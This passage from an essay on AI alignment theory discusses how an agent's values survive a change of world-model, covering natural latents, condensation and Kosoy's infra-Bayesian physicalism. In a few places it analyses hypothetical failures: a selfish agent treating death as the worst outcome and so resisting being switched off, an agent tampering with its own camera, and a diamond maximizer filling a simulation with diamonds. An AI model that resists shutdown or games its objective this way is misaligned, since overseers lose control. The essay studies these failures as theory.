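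A version of the theory that counts the digits in actual messages also has trouble with the coin. If a coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time, each flip contains about 0.88 bits of information, but a notebook for a single flip needs at least one digit, so knowing the bias doesn't shorten it. Demski (2026), in *Condensation and Relevance*, suggested grouping flips together or counting some symbols as shorter than others. In *A way to think about Condensation in the algorithmic setting*, Gillen credited Eisenstat with a different solution, in which the notebook that applies to everything assigns probabilities to the contents of the others, and these probabilities determine the length counted for those contents.

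Demski listed more general weaknesses. For some data, no arrangement comes close to perfect condensation. The theory leaves out how much computation is needed, and its rule for fetching notebooks is hard to justify except by the results it makes possible. Another commenter asked why condensation offered any hope of understanding what goes on inside AI systems. Demski replied that the theory gives some evidence that different minds would organise the same problem in similar ways, since they provably do under certain conditions. The commenter asked how strong that evidence was and remained pessimistic about mathematical theories of this kind, arguing that their theorems tend to rest on questionable assumptions that make them easy to misread. Kirchner noted that Eisenstat's paper contains no algorithm for finding a good condensation. He used the score to compare ways of extracting features from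 small language models, but did not test whether two models with good scores agree.

### What the guarantee covers

Natural latents could help the diamond maximizer that finds no labelled atoms in a nuclear universe. Either half of a diamond is enough to show that the stone is diamond. So if the atomic and nuclear models make the same predictions about the two halves, and the nuclear model explains what the halves have in common, the nuclear model must contain a counterpart of "diamond". But each half also shows what share of the carbon is carbon-13. The theorem therefore identifies both "diamond" and the isotope share, but it does not determine how the value of 10 for a diamond divides between the isotopes, and the equation for their values has as many solutions as before.

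An agent may also value something that its data don't record more than once. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* connects the theory to Wentworth's pointers problem, since natural latents are the latent variables we can hope to find in another model. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Natural Latents* objected that people often care about things that typical sensors don't come close to determining, and the authors agreed. The name on the spacecraft's plaque is probably one of these things. A perfectly fair coin is another, if the collector wants one, because biases of 0.500 and 0.501 differ by only a sixteenth of the standard error.

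Condensation could get around this only if both models contained, from the start, the question the agent cares about. Demski allows the questions at the information desk to concern anything the agent already believes in, whether or not it can observe it, so the agent could include that question. But an agent in an ontological crisis needs to find out whether the new model contains it.

Two models may agree and both be wrong. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues) distinguishes representations that stay the same across training runs from representations that match the unobserved truth. Two believers might both attribute the harvest and the village's health to the mood of the spirits, and translate each other's beliefs perfectly, even though the spirits don't exist.

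The assumption of shared predictions matters most for ontological crises, because people usually change their physics when the old physics makes a wrong prediction. Wentworth and Lorell allow the models to disagree about some things. They suggest that a scientist can make a concept likely to survive future theories by checking that it is natural over parts of the world that the old theory predicts correctly. Temperature passes this test for gases, so it carries over from the old physics to the new. For Purcell and Pound's crystal, however, the old physics makes the wrong predictions. If the new physics divides the crystal into chunks, each chunk reveals two quantities, the lattice temperature and the spin temperature. Either could be what "warm" meant, so the agent that values warm samples still has to choose between them.

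The predictions also have to agree exactly. Suppose one model predicts that two sensors will always show the same random string of a million binary digits, and another allows one chance in a thousand that the strings are unrelated. The predictions are nearly identical, but the average uncertainty about one string after seeing the other rises from zero to about 1,000 bits. A translation would still work 999 times in 1,000, but the theorem's bound would no longer show this. A commenter hoped for a version that works under approximate agreement, so that a machine only slightly better than people at predicting something would have to share their concepts of it. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledged that their theorems aren't always robust to small differences in predictions. They said a version based on Solomonoff's theory, which measures information by the length of computer programs, is robust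 to them.

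## Utility defined on computations

The collector found a counterpart for her preference in the urn model because both models made the same predictions about the coin. An agent would not have to look for counterparts if its utility function were defined on something present in every model it could adopt. Vanessa Kosoy, who thought the move to Jeffrey and Bolker unnecessary, has proposed a framework of this kind called infra-Bayesian physicalism, which defines utility on computations, meaning which programs the universe runs and what they output. She published it with Alexander Appel and discussed it a few months later in an interview, Filan (2022), *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*.

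Kosoy wanted a theory for agents that are part of the universe they reason about. AIXI's hypotheses have to predict its sensory inputs, so they need both a physical theory and a "bridge rule" that translates, for example, quantum fields into the pixels of its camera. Kosoy argues that this makes absurd hypotheses look reasonable. If someone throws a towel over the camera, AIXI has to take seriously the idea that the laws of physics change whenever all the pixels are black. That event is very simple to describe in terms of AIXI's inputs, even though a physicist would see nothing special about the camera.

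The same trouble arises if every hypothesis includes a map to a coarse model on which rewards are defined, as in Kosoy's review of Wentworth's post. With such a map, adding that the laws of physics change when all the paperclips are red makes a hypothesis only slightly more complex. Infra-Bayesian physicalism therefore doesn't define utility on physical states.

### Beliefs as sets of probabilities

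An agent inside the universe can't have a complete hypothesis about the universe, since the hypothesis would have to fit inside the agent. Kosoy's agents therefore use sets of probability distributions instead of a single one, and choose the option with the highest worst-case expected utility.

Suppose an agent knows only that a coin lands heads with a probability between 0.4 and 0.7. A bet that pays 10 on heads is worth 4 to it, and a bet that pays 10 on tails is worth 3. Both bets together are worth 10, because one of them must pay. No single probability gives these three values, because it would make the two separate values add up to 10. The framework keeps the utility function but gives up the single probability that Savage's theory and the Jeffrey–Bolker theory both assign to each proposition.

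Kosoy told Filan that averaging over the set would not help, because an agent that averages is only sure to do well if its average allows for the truth. If it assumes that certain digits are random when they actually follow a pattern, it can fail to learn even about the other digits, for which it had a correct hypothesis. An agent that plans for the worst case gets at least the value it calculated if the true distribution is in the set.

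### Which programs a universe is running

A hypothesis in this framework is a joint belief about the physical state of the universe and a list that gives an output for every program. Each hypothesis may have its own set of physical states, made of particles, fields or anything else, but the programs are the same for all hypotheses. The list can give an output even for a program that never stops, because nothing that happens could contradict it.

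The agent's beliefs about the outputs of programs and about the physical world depend on each other. If someone is about to type 7 × 9 into a calculator, the agent believes the number on the screen will match the product, even if it hasn't worked out the answer. The bridge transform uses such connections to determine which programs a universe is running. It compares what the physical world would be like under different outputs of a program. If the results differ completely, the universe is running the program. If they are the same, the agent has no reason to think the universe is running it. If they partly overlap, the size of the overlap is the highest probability that the program is not running.

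For example, an agent might care about a program that computes one day in the life of a sailor and outputs 1 if the day is good and 0 if it is bad. The agent assigns utility 10 to a universe that runs the program with output 1, 2 to one that runs it with output 0, and 0 to one that doesn't run it. It considers a theory of particles, a theory of waves, and a version of the wave theory with noise.

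| Theory | Physical state if the output is 1 | Physical state if the output is 0 | Least probability that the program runs | Utility if the output is 1 | Utility if the output is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particles | particle on the right | particle on the left | 1 | 10 | 2 |
| Waves | peak at B or C, equally likely | peak at A | 1 | 10 | 2 |
| Noisy waves | peak at B (0.8) or A (0.2) | peak at A (0.8) or B (0.2) | 0.6 | 6 | 1.2 |

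In the noisy theory, the two distributions share a probability of 0.2 at A and 0.2 at B. The probability that the program is not running could therefore be as high as 0.4, so the worst-case utility if the output is 1 is 0.6 × 10 = 6.

The particle theory and the wave theory have no states in common. A utility function defined on particle positions would be undefined for waves, and the agent would be in the same situation as de Blanc's temperature machine. Instead, the agent applies the bridge transform to each theory separately and discards the physical states, which gives it the same kind of information from both. If it replaces the particle theory with the wave theory, its utility function does not change and still concerns the sailor's day.

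The agent finds itself in the universe in the same way, since it is also a program. To test whether a theory predicts that it will see a red room, it asks whether the world would be different if its program, given a red room as input, raised its left hand instead of its right. A selfish agent might want the universe to run its program with a nice bath and tasty food as input. To choose between options, the agent supposes that its program outputs each one in turn and compares the worst case for each.

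### The monotonicity principle

Suppose the agent thinks a bad day for the sailor is worse than no day at all, and gives it a utility of −5 instead of 2. In the original version of the framework, the agent can't act on this preference, because Kosoy and Appel's monotonicity principle requires that utility never fall when the universe runs more programs. Kosoy described the principle to Filan as a "huge caveat" and the most controversial part of the framework.

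The principle follows from the bridge transform, which can make an agent certain that a program is running but never that it isn't, because any description of the universe might leave something out. We can describe the same world in terms of tennis balls, bacteria, atoms or quantum fields, and a finer description may reveal programs that a coarser one missed. Even an agent that describes the world in terms of quantum fields can't rule out that something at a finer level is computing the lives of suffering people.

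An agent that plans for the worst case must then assume that any program it dislikes is already running. If the sailor is going to have a bad day, the agent expects a utility of −5. If it gives up 1 unit of utility to stop the program, it expects −6, because in the worst case the program runs somewhere else. So it doesn't stop the program. It would give up 1 unit to make sure that the sailor had a good day, since that raises its worst case from 0 to 9.

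Kosoy and Appel proved a general version of this. If a utility function breaks the principle, the agent behaves exactly as if each outcome had the lowest value among that outcome and those in which the universe also runs more programs. In the example, a universe without the sailor's bad day also gets −5. The agent's values are then defined and determined but not faithful, because the agent had wanted to spare the sailor.

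The principle also implies that destroying everything is the worst possible outcome and that adding a separate world can never make things worse. For a selfish agent, death is the worst outcome, which is a problem for anyone who wants to be able to switch such a machine off. One critic imagined an agent that can get a child an ice cream by creating a person and torturing him for a hundred years. The agent already assumes that someone is suffering in that way inside the quarks, but it doesn't assume that they contain the ice cream. The framework doesn't count identical copies, so the new torture doesn't change the total. If the torture is worth −1,000 and the ice cream 1, the agent compares −1,000 with −999 and accepts the offer.

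This critic blamed planning for the worst case and argued that the same conclusion follows whenever extra copies of a suffering person matter less and less. Kosoy answered that it follows only if the agent also allows that any computation might be running somewhere. She and Appel had made this assumption because it made hypotheses behave well when the agent moved to a more detailed physics, which she thought was probably important for learning.

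They had considered several responses. People might not be consistent physicalists, in which case the framework would have to be extended to describe them. An agent might never be sure that death is the end, so a wish to die would reflect a belief about what follows. Or one might accept the principle. They thought a machine that obeyed it would rarely do much harm, since it would go wrong mainly when the choice was between destruction and something worse. That seems too optimistic, because many ordinary decisions, such as whether to breed animals for a miserable life, depend on whether some lives are worse than none.

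### Removing the principle

Kosoy later found a way to do without it. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) sets out her new definition, the conservative bridge transform. Roughly, the original transform keeps every possibility compatible with the hypothesis, including those in which the universe runs programs the hypothesis doesn't require. The conservative one starts only from the possibilities in which the universe runs as little as the hypothesis permits. The agent can then be confident that a program isn't running, and its utility function can take any form. If paying 1 would prevent the sailor's bad day, the agent now compares −1 with −5 and pays.

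The change has a drawback, which the post illustrates with a minimal example. Suppose the universe has only one possible physical state, and a program has two possible outputs. An agent that knows nothing about the output concludes that the program isn't running, since nothing physical depends on it. If the agent then rules out one output, it concludes that the program is running, because under the framework, a hypothesis can't contain the result of a computation that nothing has carried out. Narrowing a hypothesis could only remove possibilities under the original transform, but here it adds one. If the program were the sailor's good day, the value of the universe would rise from 0 to 10 without any physical change.

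A defender could reply that the agent must have learned the output from something, even if only its own reasoning, and that the computation took place there. This is reasonable for 7 × 9 but stranger for the sailor, because it means nobody can know exactly how his day would go without his living through it somewhere. The post treats this as an advantage, since an agent that cares about suffering will avoid simulating it in detail and use rough estimates instead.

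In the same post, Kosoy says the biggest remaining gap is the missing connection to learning theory. Nobody had yet proved how well such an agent would do compared with one that knew the true hypothesis from the start. Kosoy also thinks that part of the old principle survives as a limit on learning, because an agent can learn that a program is running but can't confidently learn that it isn't.

### A domain that physics does not revise

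The framework still counts against the claim that ontological crises arise because utility is a function on a fixed set of states. Its utility function has a fixed domain, made up of the possible lists of outputs and the facts about those outputs that the physical world determines. The agent can replace its theory of physics without changing this domain.

A utility function over observations also has a fixed domain, but the agent that valued its own observations lost track of the cell its builders cared about. The sailor's program can run where the agent will never see it, so an agent that cares about the sailor has no reason to tamper with its own camera.

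The set of programs is a good choice because nobody expects to revise it. A program's output doesn't depend on which physical theory is true. We can also list every program in advance, because each is a finite string of symbols in a known language, whereas nobody could have listed the states of a world with neutrons before thinking of neutrons. The published definitions cover only finitely many programs, so an agent would still have to choose which to include, much as Savage's cook has to choose a small world. But the agent could describe any program it left out.

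This also helps with the second cell of de Blanc's corridor. If the builders describe their goal with a program that starts at the left end and counts one step, the program gives an answer for a corridor of any length, even if nobody has considered one with five cells. If they wrote down only four utilities, they still have to choose a program.

The diamond maximizer shows how much depends on that choice. Kosoy and Appel suggested that its programmers pick a physical theory in which they can define diamond. The machine would then want the universe to run that theory's program on a history that contains a lot of diamond. They regarded the choice between theories, such as everyday chemistry or quantum mechanics, as a matter of definition. They did not settle how to handle theories that involve chance.

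Suppose the programmers pick the theory in which atoms have no parts. Carbon atoms never change in this theory, but real carbon-14 decays into nitrogen, so the theory's program makes false predictions about some real stones. A stone that doesn't behave as the program predicts is presumably not running it. At worst, no real diamond would count, and the machine would do best to build a computer, simulate a universe that follows the atomic theory, and fill that universe with diamonds.

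The programmers could try to prevent this by leaving parts of the theory open, which the framework allows. They would then have to decide how far a stone may depart from the atomic theory and still count as diamond. This is the ontology identification problem again, but they would face it while writing the utility function rather than after the machine had changed its theory of physics.

### Values that are not about computations

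In infra-Bayesian physicalism, a simulation of a thing is as good as the thing, so by its standards a machine that fills a computer with simulated diamonds isn't making a mistake. Filan asked Kosoy about someone who wants chairs if the world is classical and sofas if it is quantum, and she replied that an agent in her framework can't have such a preference. Nor can it prefer a quantum universe that contains a simulation of a classical one to a classical universe that contains a simulation of a quantum one. Kosoy said people may find this objectionable, or may find it liberating because they needn't worry about whether we live in a simulation.

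The framework also ignores how many copies of a computation there are. Kosoy argues that no one can say where one copy ends and another begins. Two servers in different rooms look like two copies, but it is much less clear how many copies run on one computer that performs every step twice to catch errors, or on one with thicker wires. This is a good argument against counting copies of a program, but it doesn't show that someone who wants to save two identical villages rather than one is confused.

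Defining utility on computations probably captures many values well enough. Most people who want their friends to be happy would be satisfied if the right computations were running, at least if their friends were living ordinary lives. The definition seems to fit less well for someone who wants an original painting and not a perfect copy, or who pays to have a name engraved on a spacecraft and would feel cheated by a simulated plaque. A believer who wants her ancestors' spirits to be content can't specify which program she values, because her family's stories don't describe one.

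An agent that already has such values must find a program for each thing it cares about before it can adopt the framework, so moving to computations is itself a change of ontology for that agent. It at least has an obvious place to look for the sailor's happiness, but no program can single out the original painting, because any program that computes the painting also computes the copy.
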